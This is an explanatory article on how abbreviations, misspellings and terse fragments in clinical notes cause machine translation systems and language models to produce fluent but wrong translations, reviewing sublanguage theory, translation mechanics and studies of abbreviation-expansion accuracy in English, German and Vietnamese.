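# Machine translation of clinical notes: how abbreviations, misspellings and terse style cause errors that mislead medical AI

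## What clinical notes are like and how machines translate them

A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes in a patient's record, such as a progress note on the ward, a discharge summary when the patient goes home, or a radiologist's report on a scan. Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language (the source) into another (the target). Developers train most translation software on ordinary edited prose, which clinical notes barely resemble. The line below is invented, but most doctors in an American hospital could read it at a glance.

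> 58F w/ PMH HTN, s/p CABG, c/o SOB x3d, denies CP

| In the note | Written out | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 58F | 58-year-old woman | F gives the sex; the word "patient" never appears |
| w/ PMH | with a past medical history of | A list of earlier or long-standing illnesses follows |
| HTN | hypertension | High blood pressure |
| s/p | status post | "After": the next item has already happened, perhaps years ago |
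| CABG | coronary artery bypass graft | An operation that routes blood around narrowed heart arteries |
| c/o | complains of | The patient reports a symptom; the phrase carries no hint of grumbling |
| SOB | shortness of breath | |
| x3d | for three days | |
| denies CP | reports no chest pain | "Denies" records a negative answer, with no suspicion that she is lying |

Written out in full, the note describes a 58-year-old woman with a history of high blood pressure and a previous coronary artery bypass operation. She complains of shortness of breath for the past three days and reports no chest pain.

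The note's eleven items expand to 33 words. Only one of the items, "denies", is an ordinary English word spelled in full, and doctors use it in a specialized sense. "CP" can also stand for cerebral palsy, and nothing in the line rules that out. The reader settles on chest pain because doctors always ask breathless heart patients about it.

### Clinical notes as a sublanguage

Linguists would call the language of clinical notes a sublanguage, the form that a language takes within one field. The idea comes from the American linguist Zellig Harris. *The Significance of Sublanguage for Automatic Translation* (Kittredge, 1985) quotes his 1968 definition, under which a subset of a language's sentences counts as a sublanguage if it is "closed under some or all of the operations defined in the language". A set is closed under an operation, such as negating a sentence or turning it into a question,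 if applying it to any sentence in the set gives another sentence in the set. For example, if the sublanguage of mathematical analysis contains a sentence saying that a theorem solves a problem, it also contains the question whether the theorem does so and the statement that it does not. In his lecture *Subsets of sentences*, Harris gave the elementary sentences of English, such as "night falls", as a set that is not closed, since any operation on them produces a sentence that is no longer elementary.

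In another lecture, *Subject-matter sublanguages*, Harris took a looser approach to the same idea, one that matters more for clinical notes. He started from the topic. People who write only what is relevant to one well-ordered part of the world use words in a restricted way. English grammar permits both "polypeptides were washed in hydrochloric acid" and "hydrochloric acid was washed in polypeptides", but a laboratory report will contain only the first. The report therefore has word classes that English as a whole lacks, one for things that are washed (cells, tissue, molecules) and one for the liquids they are washed in, with a fixed order between the two. Harris added that in immunology papers, antibodies "appear in" a cell or "are found in" it, and the two expressions behave as a single verb. He concluded that the grammar of a sublanguage is not just a subset of the whole language's grammar,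 because it has constraints that the whole language lacks. It also leaves some of the whole language's constraints unused.

Naomi Sager's group at New York University, the Linguistic String Project, applied this to medical records. Marsh and Sager (1982), in *Analysis and Processing of Compact Text*, ran eight discharge summaries, each a page or two long, through a computer grammar of English that the group had extended for medicine. Their dictionary sorted medical words into classes, such as diagnoses, body parts and medications, according to the words they occur with. Eighteen classes were enough to describe the main sentence types. Marsh and Sager found 41 patterns of subject, verb and object, which they grouped into six broad ones. The most common, with 53% of occurrences, pairs an examination or a body function with a finding, as in "Lungs clear". All six appeared in the first summary.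 A general grammar of English treats "Patient admitted to hospital on 11/5/81" and "Meningitis admitted to hospital" alike, but only the first is possible in records of this kind.

Fragments made up 49% of the sentences. They followed rules too, and Marsh and Sager sorted them by what the writer had left out.

| Left out | Example | Full form | Share of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object, or subject and verb | Stiff neck and fever. | Patient had stiff neck and fever. | 63% |
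| Tense and the verb "be" | Brain scan negative. | Brain scan was negative. | 22% |
| Subject, tense and "be" before an adjective | Positive for heart disease and diabetes. | Patient (or test, or exam) is positive for heart disease and diabetes. | 8% |
| Subject only | Was seen by local doctor. | Patient was seen by local doctor. | 5% |
| Subject, tense and "be" before a participle | Treated for meningitis. | Patient was treated for meningitis. | 2% |
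| Subject, tense and "be" before an infinitive | To be followed in hematology clinic. | Patient is to be followed in hematology clinic. | a single case |

Marsh and Sager held that a reader can always restore the missing words, because writers drop only small grammatical words, which English drops elsewhere too, or stock nouns such as "patient". Their example "Positive for heart disease and diabetes" weakens the claim slightly, since the reader needs context to tell whether the patient, a test or an examination was positive. Some omissions are harder to notice than a missing verb. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (2018) gives the example "Tongue deviates slightly to the left but full strength", where the reader must work out that "strength" refers to the tongue muscle.

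Friedman, Kra and Rzhetsky (2002) later applied Harris's theory to two biomedical sublanguages, patient reports and molecular biology articles. They described the categories of things each kind of text discusses and how those categories combine. In patient reports, a finding is linked to a place in the body, a severity and a degree of certainty, whereas molecular biology articles are mostly about how genes and proteins act on one another. On this account, a sublanguage has a restricted subject matter, word classes that combine in fixed patterns, and rules about what a writer may leave out.

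The terse, specialized style of clinical notes once seemed likely to make machine translation easier. Kittredge argued in 1985 that, for the next decade or two, high-quality automatic translation seemed possible only for sublanguages. His main example was METEO, a Canadian system for translating weather bulletins. Bulletin sentences have no tensed verbs and hardly any articles, so they look a lot like clinical notes. METEO used a grammar written only for bulletins. Such a grammar is small and excludes many readings that standard English would allow. Kittredge also found that English and French texts from the same technical field are often more alike in structure than texts from two different fields in one language.

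Ngo, Sager and colleagues, in *A Medical Language Processor for Two Indo-European Languages*, judged the syntax and semantics of clinical narrative to be quite similar across Indo-European languages. Finnish is not Indo-European, but *Characteristics of Finnish and Swedish intensive care nursing narratives* (2011) reports that notes in both languages lack subjects and are full of non-standard abbreviations. Some shorthand also has direct counterparts, such as "St. p.", which German-speaking doctors write where Americans write "s/p". A translator who knew how clinicians write in both languages would often have an easy job.

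Clinical notes have a regular structure, but because of how clinicians write, they lack the closed vocabulary of a weather bulletin. Kittredge measured closure by counting how many different words appear as a text grows. Agricultural market reports used fewer than 200 root words in 5,000 words of running text, while a register of trademarks used more than 1,100, with no sign of levelling off. Marsh and Sager found that new sentence patterns stopped appearing almost at once in their documents, but when they moved from one medical subfield to another, 27% of the vocabulary in the new documents was new.

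### Why clinicians write this way, and how much the style varies

Clinicians write mostly for colleagues who already know the situation. Kreuzthaler, Brochhausen and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems*, give the emergency-room line "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min". It describes a minimally conscious patient in life-threatening shock, with a pale face, cold skin, a blood pressure of 90 over 45 and a pulse of 130 beats a minute. Their fully explicit version takes nearly sixty words, which a colleague would find tedious. The first assessment of an emergency patient always covers the same few measurements, so the reader needs only the values. That reader would also understand "palle", or "130/s" where the writer meant 130 a minute, but an automated decision-support system would not, and the wrong unit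 could do considerable harm.

Kreuzthaler and colleagues compare clinical language to WhatsApp messages and tweets, which people also write in a hurry, putting content before form. MCP can also stand for the metacarpophalangeal joint (the knuckle), monocalcium phosphate or the Medical College of Pennsylvania, so a journal's copy editor would have asked what it meant.

Clinicians do not always understand each other's abbreviations. In *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records* (2023), 46 hospital doctors and nurses wrote down what 20 abbreviations meant to them. More than half gave the intended meaning for only four of the 20. Nobody read AP as abdominal pain, the writer's intended meaning.

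The way a note is entered can affect the errors it contains. Some doctors dictate to a typist, some type for themselves and some use speech recognition. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), the speech recogniser's output for 75 discharge summaries contained 3,892 errors. Professional transcriptionists cut that to 195, and 163 remained in the versions that the doctors signed, or about two per summary. Office notes ended up with fewer errors, with 83 notes going from 2,513 errors to 53.

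Style also depends on the kind of note. According to *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* (2023), radiology reports tend to use formal, complete sentences, primary care notes tend to use abbreviations and fragments, and discharge summaries often contain long sentences that recount events in order. An admission note may include the patient's own description in lay words. Length varies too. In *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* (2025), a study of 138,250 notes from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, pathology notes averaged about 24 sentences, progress notes about 17 and radiology notes fewer than five.

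Clinical notes also vary with who writes them. A novice doctor may write longer reports than an experienced one and include low-level findings that the experienced doctor would omit. Most of the 36 cancer-care providers in *Significant and Distinctive n-Grams in Oncology Notes* (2019) mixed particular words and templates with expressions unique to them. Hospitals have local vocabularies too. For example, the name "LDS Hospital" (Latter-Day Saints) is meaningful in Utah but much less so elsewhere. Wards that use several languages also mix them in their records. In *Clinical Natural Language Processing in languages other than English*, Névéol, Dalianis and colleagues (2018) describe Bulgarian records that contain Bulgarian terms in Cyrillic alongside Latin and English terms in the Latin alphabet.

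Researchers have counted abbreviations more often than any other feature of clinical notes. In *Diagnosis decoded*, a 2025 study of the diagnosis sections in German discharge summaries, 92.0% of the sections contained at least one abbreviation, and abbreviations made up 14.5% of all words. The study cites earlier figures for whole summaries of 8.9% and 20.1% from two Australian audits and 9.3% from American orthopaedic surgery. The figures probably vary partly because some researchers count units and the names of laboratory tests as abbreviations and others do not. Overall, about one word in ten in discharge documents seems to be an abbreviation, within a factor of two.

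The number of different abbreviations matters more for translation than how often abbreviations occur. The 100 Austrian summaries in *Structure, content, unsafe abbreviations, and completeness of discharge summaries* (2021) contained 750 different abbreviations. The 200 Australian letters in *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (2025) contained 350, of which 49% occurred only once. Those account for only about a tenth of the 1,668 uses, so a short glossary would cover most of the abbreviations a translator meets. The rest form an open-ended list, and according to *Diagnosis decoded*, some are specific to one specialty, one hospital or even one physician.

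Misspelling rates are harder to establish, because studies count different things. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* (2019) cites an earlier estimate that generic drug names are misspelled in up to one in six entries, but that estimate is for electronic drug information systems, not clinical notes. The pattern of errors is clearer. In *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* (2019), about half of the misspellings of the chosen terms were missing letters, both in surgical pathology notes and in emergency and progress notes.

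### How a translation model works

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network trained on sentences paired with their translations. *Neural Machine Translation of Clinical Text* (Han, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2023) describes several such systems, including Marian, which is small, and Meta's NLLB, which is very large and covers more than 200 languages. They all follow much the same steps.

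The software first splits the source text into tokens, which are often pieces of words. Marian uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A common word becomes one token, but a rare string such as "HTN" may be split into two or three fragments that also occur inside unrelated words.

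An encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Through a mechanism called attention, each vector takes in information from the other tokens in the sentence, so the vector for "bank" near "river" differs from the vector for "bank" near "loan". At this stage the model can work out what an ambiguous abbreviation means, if the surrounding words are informative.

A decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoded source and the tokens it has already written. It has no access to later positions, since they do not exist yet. If $x$ is the source text and $y = y_1, \ldots, y_T$ is a translation of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

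$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the translations in the sentence pairs. To translate, the system searches for a $y$ with a high score. It may take the most likely token at each step, or keep several candidate translations and choose one at the end.

Suppose such a system is translating "denies CP" into Spanish and has already written "niega" ("denies"). In this example, the probabilities are illustrative and each Spanish word is one token. The next word is "dolor" ("pain") with probability 0.3 or "parálisis" ("palsy") with probability 0.5, because CP meant cerebral palsy more often than chest pain in the training pairs. The probability of "torácico" ("of the chest") after "dolor" is 0.8, and the probability of "cerebral" after "parálisis" is 0.95. "Dolor torácico" therefore scores 0.3 × 0.8 =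 0.24, and "parálisis cerebral" scores 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The system outputs a grammatically correct Spanish sentence saying that the patient denies having cerebral palsy.

### What edited prose leaves out

The 0.95 in that example comes almost entirely from the decoder's training rather than the note, because "cerebral" follows "parálisis" in nearly any Spanish text. Each step in the formula depends on the target words so far as well as on the source, so once the system has misread the source and written one wrong word, it completes the phrase with the words that usually follow. The formula also has no outcome for "illegible". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one whatever the source looks like, so the system always writes something. A human translator who could not make out the abbreviation might leave a query in the margin.

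Translation models trained on edited prose are more likely to misinterpret clinical notes. Clinical abbreviations are rare in the training data or appear there with other meanings. Sentences without subjects or verbs are also rare, yet many target languages require the model to supply a subject, tense or gender. Terse notes also provide little context, since a line of eleven items has few surrounding words to clarify any one of them.

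Researchers had met a milder form of this problem before neural translation existed. A post on the language-processing blog Earning My Turns (2007) mentions several teams that got little improvement when they tried to adapt parsers (programs that analyse sentence structure) from newswire to biochemical abstracts. The blogger attributed this to Harris's point about grammar, and to statistics. General language has a much longer tail of rare words and combinations than technical sublanguages do, so the patterns a program learns from general language don't fit technical text well.

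In *Enriching Biomedical Knowledge for Low-resource Language Through Large-Scale Translation*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2022) began with a leading English–Vietnamese neural machine translation system. It scored 45.47 on general text but only 38.69 on medical text on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. They then used the system to translate a million English abstracts from PubMed, the database of medical research papers, and trained it further on the results. Its medical score rose to 45.61, level with general text, so more text could close the gap in medical vocabulary.

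Phan and colleagues then used the improved system to translate MedNLI, a set of English sentence pairs based on an American hospital database. They found what they called a distinct sublanguage, with abbreviations, misspellings and inconsistent punctuation. The system left PMH untranslated in "Patient has no PMH", an error that a Vietnamese reader can at least see. It translated "Patient is post op" as a sentence meaning that the patient had recovered, an error that a reader could not detect from the Vietnamese alone. It also made errors when the spelling and grammar were correct, turning a post-term delivery into a pre-term one. Phan and colleagues give examples but no error rate, so it is unclear how often such errors occurred. The examples are still fairly strong evidence that a system can translate the prose of medical journals well and misread notes.

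Hardly anyone has the translated notes needed to train machines for this task, because notes are confidential and hospitals seldom have a reason to translate them in bulk. Han and colleagues knew of no openly available clinical translation data for any language pair other than English and Spanish. Even their English–Spanish test material consisted of 202 case reports on COVID-19, a long list of clinical terms and another of concept names from biomedical terminologies. Doctors write case reports for publication, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a system translates notes from the ward.

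Exposure to notes is probably not enough by itself either. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) tested language models trained on large numbers of real notes. The models performed tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, not translation. When the researchers replaced phrases in the test sentences with common medical abbreviations, making at most one change per example, ClinicalBERT's accuracy on that inference task fell from 82.35% to 75.19%. ClinicalBERT is now an old model, but it was trained on far more clinical shorthand than an ordinary translation system is.

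### Dedicated systems and general language models

The systems described so far are dedicated NMT networks, which only translate. A general language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, can also translate. Its developers train it to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, most of which are not translations, and then tune it to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a translation in plain words.

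The formula stays the same, but $x$ now covers everything in the prompt: the instruction, the note and anything else the user adds. Many dedicated systems translate one sentence at a time, or a limited stretch of text (the Vietnamese system was limited to 512 tokens). A general model can take the whole note, and often the patient's earlier notes, so a diagnosis on line 2 can clarify an abbreviation on line 20. Unlike with a standard dedicated system, the user can also tell it that the text is a cardiology discharge summary, attach the hospital's own list of abbreviations, or ask it to mark the items it cannot resolve.

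That freedom also lets a general model paraphrase, tidy up, or add a detail that the note only suggests, in a translation that can read better than the original. Fluent misreadings can still arise in the same way, since each token depends on the ones before it. But a model trained on broad medical text, with the whole note as input, should be considerably more likely to get the first step right. In early 2023, Kreuzthaler and colleagues were already impressed by how robustly web translation engines such as DeepL and Google Translate, and then ChatGPT, processed human language. Error rates from the NMT systems of 2022 therefore do not carry over to current general models, though the kinds of error may well do so.

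Dedicated systems have kept some advantages. Many are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so no patient data leaves the building, and a small system can translate better than a much larger one. Han and colleagues trained three systems further on about 250,000 English–Spanish medical segments. On COVID-19 case reports, the small Marian model scored 38.18 on one version of BLEU, against 37.74 for a version of NLLB many times its size and 34.30 for another large Meta model that had started without any Spanish. Marian's lead over NLLB in BLEU was tiny, but the experts who read the translations preferred Marian's by a wide margin.

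### Who translates notes, and why

Researchers translate notes so that they can use English tools. Névéol and colleagues searched PubMed in January 2017 for work on natural language processing (software for human language) and found 435 publications on languages other than English, compared with 4,486 for the field as a whole. A German hospital that wants to extract diagnoses from its records can build software for German, or it can translate the notes and run an existing English program on them. One group took the second approach with cTAKES, an open-source program that extracts medical concepts from English notes. Névéol and colleagues describe its performance on translated German as moderate.

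Dataset builders translate existing datasets to avoid starting from scratch. Phan and colleagues made a Vietnamese benchmark for medical reasoning by translating MedNLI, an English one with 14,522 examples labelled by doctors. Machine translation of the whole set took negligible time, but correcting the translations required bilingual premedical students, a written guideline and a list of abbreviations made for the task.

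Other projects need to pool patients from several countries, especially for rare diseases. Névéol and colleagues mention Phelan-McDermid syndrome, which had about 900 known cases worldwide; families run an international registry for it that includes health records. Records from different countries can also be combined without translation. For death certificates, the World Health Organization has developed IRIS, a program that converts each certificate directly into international disease codes, with a separate module for each of seven languages.

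Care across borders is a more urgent use. A traveller may come home from a hospital abroad with a discharge summary that the family doctor cannot read, or a migrant may arrive with years of records in another language. The clinician reading the translation can notice that something does not fit and ask the patient. Han and colleagues described machine translation of clinical text for decision-making as still relatively new, although earlier work had found machine translation useful in health communication, especially when a person corrected the output.

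Patients translate their own records too, now that many hospitals let them read their notes online. They need the most help and are the least able to spot a mistake, because it takes clinical training to fill the gaps in a note. Clinicians may not write differently when patients can read their notes. *Significant and Distinctive n-Grams in Oncology Notes* compared cancer-care providers' notes from before and after their institution introduced OpenNotes, which gives patients access to their notes. The number of different common phrases did not change on average, though it rose sharply for nine providers and fell for eight. Counting phrases is a crude test of plain writing, but there was no sign of a general move towards it.

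## Abbreviations

To translate an abbreviation correctly, a system has to identify the meaning the writer intended and then find what clinicians who write in the target language use for it. A system that translates "CP" as cerebral palsy when the patient has chest pain has failed at the first step, even if its Spanish is good. "HTN" in an American note almost always means hypertension, but a system that leaves it unchanged in a Spanish translation has failed at the second step, because Spanish doctors write "HTA", for *hipertensión arterial*.

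The two steps require different knowledge. Enough context can show what an abbreviation means, but the context in an English note can't show that Spanish doctors write HTA. A model can only reproduce that usage if it appeared often enough in its training text.

### Choosing the sense

Even spotting an abbreviation can be hard. Kirchhoff and Turner (2016), in *Unsupervised Resolution of Acronyms and Abbreviations in Nursing Notes*, worked with notes by nurses in a cardiac intensive care unit, who used capitals inconsistently and left full stops out of acronyms. In those notes, "is" can mean the verb or incentive spirometry, a breathing exercise. A translation system that takes it for the verb omits the exercise. Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, found 180 medical abbreviations that are also English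 words, such as "us" for ultrasound.

Roughly a quarter of the words in the nursing notes Kirchhoff and Turner studied were abbreviations, and 75% of those abbreviations had more than one possible expansion. They collected the expansions from medical websites and listed seven for "pt": patient, physical therapy, physical therapist, patient teaching, pint, prothrombin time and protime, though the last two are the same blood-clotting test. Rajkomar and colleagues give a sentence in which "ms" occurs five times, as the title Ms and then as multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate, musculoskeletal and mental status.

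Clinicians can misread abbreviations too. Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *PLACID*, retell a case in which a clinician unfamiliar with the use of "CA" for cancer read it as cardiac arrest. The patient received resuscitation drugs that did harm, and chemotherapy was delayed.

Bayes' rule separates what the reader of an abbreviation gets from the note from what the reader brings to it:

$$p(\text{sense} \mid \text{context}) \propto p(\text{context} \mid \text{sense}) \times p(\text{sense})$$

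The first factor on the right measures how well the surrounding words fit a sense. The second, the prior, is how common the sense is regardless of the surrounding words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so multiplying the two factors for each sense gives the probabilities once the results are scaled to add up to one.

Suppose a note from a heart clinic contains the line "hx MS, c/o fatigue", meaning the patient has a history of MS and complains of fatigue. All the numbers in the table are illustrative. The priors for general text, 80, 15 and 5 per cent, come from a made-up example by Aithal and colleagues.

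| Sense of "MS" | p(context given sense) | Prior in general text | Probability with that prior | Prior in heart clinic notes | Probability with that prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.02 | 0.80 | 78% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 22% | 0.80 | 92% |
| Morphine sulfate | 0.001 | 0.05 | under 1% | 0.10 | under 1% |

With the general prior, multiple sclerosis gets 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0160 and mitral stenosis gets 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045. Dividing each by the total for all three senses, 0.02055, gives 78% and 22%. The system outputs multiple sclerosis even though the line fits mitral stenosis slightly better. With the heart clinic's prior, it outputs mitral stenosis.

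In general text, "MS" has a 0.80 probability of meaning multiple sclerosis and a 0.15 probability of meaning mitral stenosis, a ratio of about 5.3 to 1. A system that starts from these probabilities will choose mitral stenosis, the correct reading here, only if the context fits it more than 5.3 times as well. Fatigue, which is common in both diseases, fits it only 1.5 times as well. If the line also mentioned an enlarged left atrium, a typical result of mitral stenosis, the ratio might be 100, and the probability of mitral stenosis would rise to about 95% even with the general prior. So a system trained on general text can do well on a full paragraph and badly on the five-word lines that are common in clinical notes.

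Training makes a neural translation model more likely to output the senses that were frequent in its sentence pairs. This has much the same effect as a prior, although the model never multiplies these numbers explicitly. Giving the model more context or specifying where the note comes from can correct for this.

Kirchhoff and Turner used the earlier sentences of a note to interpret ambiguous abbreviations. For example, "hr" is more likely to mean heart rate than hour if the nurse has already mentioned blood pressure. This context raised their system's accuracy on ambiguous abbreviations from 69.4% to 71.6%. The gain is small, but the language models of 2016 were weak, and the right expansion was often missing from the system's list of options. Even a system that always picked the best option on the list would have reached only about 81%.

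*Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes a system that expands abbreviations in mixed Korean and English clinical text. A language model receives the text along with the name of the department. If the department is cardiology, "PCI" becomes percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. In a cancer department, it could be prophylactic cranial irradiation, which is radiotherapy to the brain. If the department doesn't make the meaning clear, the model searches the web. Its output has the form "Expanded Phrase (ABBR)", so a reader can still see the original abbreviation and question the expansion.

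### Finding the form the target language uses

Phan, Dang and colleagues published some of the machine translations from their Vietnamese benchmark, ViMedNLI, next to the versions that people replaced them with. The benchmark consists of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence in each pair comes from the American hospital database MIMIC-III. The set has 11,232 pairs for training, 1,395 for development and 1,422 for testing, which add up to 14,049, though the paper gives a total of 14,522 elsewhere. Phan and colleagues chose this sentence-comparison task partly because they expected a mistranslated medical term to do less damage in it than in tasks where software must find the exact names of diseases or drugs.

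When the researchers and their premedical students corrected the machine's output, they could keep each abbreviation in English, write the phrase out in Vietnamese, or use a Vietnamese abbreviation. To find out which form Vietnamese readers would recognise, they looked the terms up on medical websites, blogs and online dictionaries. They also fixed the system's mistranslations of misspelled words.

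Three translations into Vietnamese show that an abbreviation's letters give little indication of whether to copy or translate it. In a sentence about an electrocardiogram, the system copied "QRS", the name of one part of the heart's electrical trace. This was acceptable because Vietnamese doctors use the same letters, and the human translation only adds a word to make it the QRS complex. The system also copied "PMH" (past medical history), but Vietnamese does not use those letters, so the corrected sentence has the full phrase, *tiền sử bệnh*. With "post op" (after an operation), the system got the meaning itself wrong and translated it as "recovered".

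A translator who knows what an abbreviation means can nearly always write it out in full, which is often the safest choice. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) translated 63 German notes into English with the offline program LibreTranslate, and two reviewers with experience in psychiatry checked each note against the German. The team expanded "TR" to "therapeutic range" and shortened "Hausarzt" (family doctor) to "GP".

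An abbreviation can therefore end up in the translation in five ways.

| Outcome | Example | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | English "PMH" stays "PMH" in Vietnamese | A visible gap, unless the letters are international, as with QRS |
| Expanded wrongly | English "post op" becomes "recovered" in Vietnamese | A fluent, false statement |
| Expanded correctly | German "TR" becomes "therapeutic range" in English | The meaning in full |
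| Replaced by the target language's own abbreviation | English "HTN" becomes "HTA" in Spanish | What a Spanish colleague would have written |
| Copied into a language where the letters mean something else | German "HT" (*Herzton*, heart sound) stays "HT" in English | A different finding, such as hypertension |

Copying an abbreviation unchanged can be as misleading as expanding it wrongly, as the last row shows. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis* (Tang, Verket and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes out the abbreviations in German notes and then translates the notes into English. It uses a separate abbreviation dictionary for each language. In the paper's English example, the candidates for "HT" are hypertension and head trauma. A copied "AP" can mislead in the same way, because English terminologies list it as abdominal pain, while German doctors use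 it for *alkalische Phosphatase*, an enzyme measured in routine blood tests.

Sometimes the context supports the wrong reading of an abbreviation. In *Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives*, Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler (2025) had GPT-4o write short snippets in the style of German notes. One uses "HT" for a pulsating heart sound, next to a slightly raised "BD" (*Blutdruck*, blood pressure). If a system translates "BD" correctly but copies "HT", the English line has HT beside a raised blood pressure, and most readers will take it to mean hypertension. If it copies "BD" too, a British reader will take that to mean "twice a day", its usual meaning in British notes.

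### How well language models resolve abbreviations

Most research on abbreviations covers only the first step, in a single language, usually English. The software receives a snippet of a note and has to write out the abbreviations.

The leading system in 2022 came from Rajkomar and colleagues at Google. To avoid training on patient records, they took health-related web pages and replaced phrases with abbreviations. For example, "patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". They trained T5, a language model built to turn one text into another, to reverse the change. Because "patient" occurs far more often on the web than "posterior tibialis", which also shortens to "pt", they limited common phrases and added copies of rare ones to make the frequencies more even.

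The model's score was the share of abbreviations that it both noticed and expanded correctly. The largest version, with 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), scored 92.1% on snippets of real notes from the University of Minnesota, 95.7% on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital and 97.0% on snippets that clinicians invented for the study. Among the abbreviations it noticed that had only one possible meaning, the model correctly expanded more than 99%.

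The researchers inserted most of the abbreviations tested in the Boston summaries themselves, using their own dictionary, which may have inflated the model's score. This probably matters little, because a doctor who graded 154 abbreviations already in the original summaries found that the model had expanded 147 correctly (95.5%). The comparison with humans is less reliable. The model scored 97.6% against 88.7% for doctors certified in internal medicine, but the test used only 30 invented snippets and three doctors. The doctors lost some points for leaving abbreviations such as "cm" as they were, which a colleague would hardly count as a mistake. Laypeople scored 28.6% on their own and 74.5% with Google, which is more relevant to patients who try to read their own records.

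Rajkomar and colleagues also found that larger versions of their model expanded abbreviations more accurately but left more of them untouched. Half of the web snippets in the training text already contained other abbreviations, which were the same in the input and the desired output, and the researchers suspected that this taught the model to copy. They solved most of the problem by feeding the model's output back in as input and by taking less likely outputs that changed something. A translation model would presumably learn the same habit from pairs of translated sentences in which "PMH" or "MRI" appears on both sides.

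General language models without special training for the task have had mixed results. Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025), in *ACE-ICD*, gave models from Meta's Llama 3 family a one-line instruction to expand every acronym and tested them on the Boston data that Rajkomar and colleagues had prepared. Models of all sizes detected most of the abbreviations (84.5% to 90.5%), but the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, expanded 18.8% correctly, and the largest, with 70 billion, expanded 60.8% correctly.

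The true figure for the largest model is higher, because answers had to match the exact wording of the reference. For instance, "angiography" was marked wrong where the reference had "angiogram". But more lenient scoring added at most four points, and many of the errors were real. The 70-billion-parameter model expanded "opa" as "office of personnel administration" instead of oropharyngeal airway, a device that keeps a patient's throat open. It expanded "p.a.", for physician assistant, as "personal assistant". One would expect these errors from a model that learned abbreviations from office documents.

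Aithal and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a single computer. The general-purpose models among them detected 98.8% of abbreviations but expanded only 65.5% correctly. Passing each detected abbreviation to a model with medical training raised that to about 81%. The test sentences came from PubMed abstracts, which are edited prose, so this is weak evidence about notes. A simple table of each abbreviation's most frequent sense would have scored about 90%, because only 9.7% of the test items used a sense other than the most frequent one in the collection, although nobody has such a table for a new hospital. On another set made from PubMed abstracts, *Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did substantially better than Llama models.

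A system's measured accuracy on abbreviations can depend heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues' system compares the words around an abbreviation with stored examples of each possible sense and picks the closest match. It got 96.1% right on the Minnesota snippets but only 64.5% on the 302 snippets that clinicians had invented for Rajkomar and colleagues, which contain more than 380 different abbreviations. Tang and colleagues had found no examples for 59 of those abbreviations.

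Researchers have used the Minnesota set for over a decade, but it covers only 75 abbreviations. Kirchhoff and Turner looked up the abbreviations from their intensive care notes in a sense inventory published in 2012, apparently the one behind the Minnesota set, and found only 7% of them. Scores above 95% on the set are therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles the many rare abbreviations used in only one ward.

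Tang and colleagues also varied how close a match had to be before the system expanded an abbreviation. With the loosest setting, it tried to expand 98.7% of the abbreviations in the invented snippets and got 65.4% of those right. With a stricter setting, it tried 38.8% and got 76.1% of those right. The stricter setting made the expansions more reliable, but it left most abbreviations unexpanded, and about a quarter of the expansions were still wrong.

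### Languages other than English

Results outside English are fewer and mostly worse. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on abbreviations in clinical notes and found too little work on languages other than English and on single-letter abbreviations.

Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler used notes from the heart, skin and cancer departments of an Austrian hospital network. Their test has 500 snippets of about 100 characters, each with "AP", "HT" or "VA" in the middle. GPT-4 had expanded 65% of these abbreviations correctly, compared with 98% on part of the English Minnesota set. The researchers also tried searching for the most similar snippet among examples written by GPT-4o. This method reached 69%, but the difference from GPT-4 was within the margin of error. When GPT-4o wrote the examples without seeing real snippets,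 accuracy fell below 50%. Those examples were full sentences and sometimes contained nonsense words.

The 33-point gap should not be attributed entirely to German. The three acronyms are short and very ambiguous, and 100 characters gives even a doctor little context. The Minnesota set has been online since 2012, so GPT-4 may have been trained on it. Still, Tang and colleagues note that an earlier method with 73% accuracy on the invented English snippets did far worse on German abbreviations. They did not test their own German expansion step, even though the translation into English depends on it.

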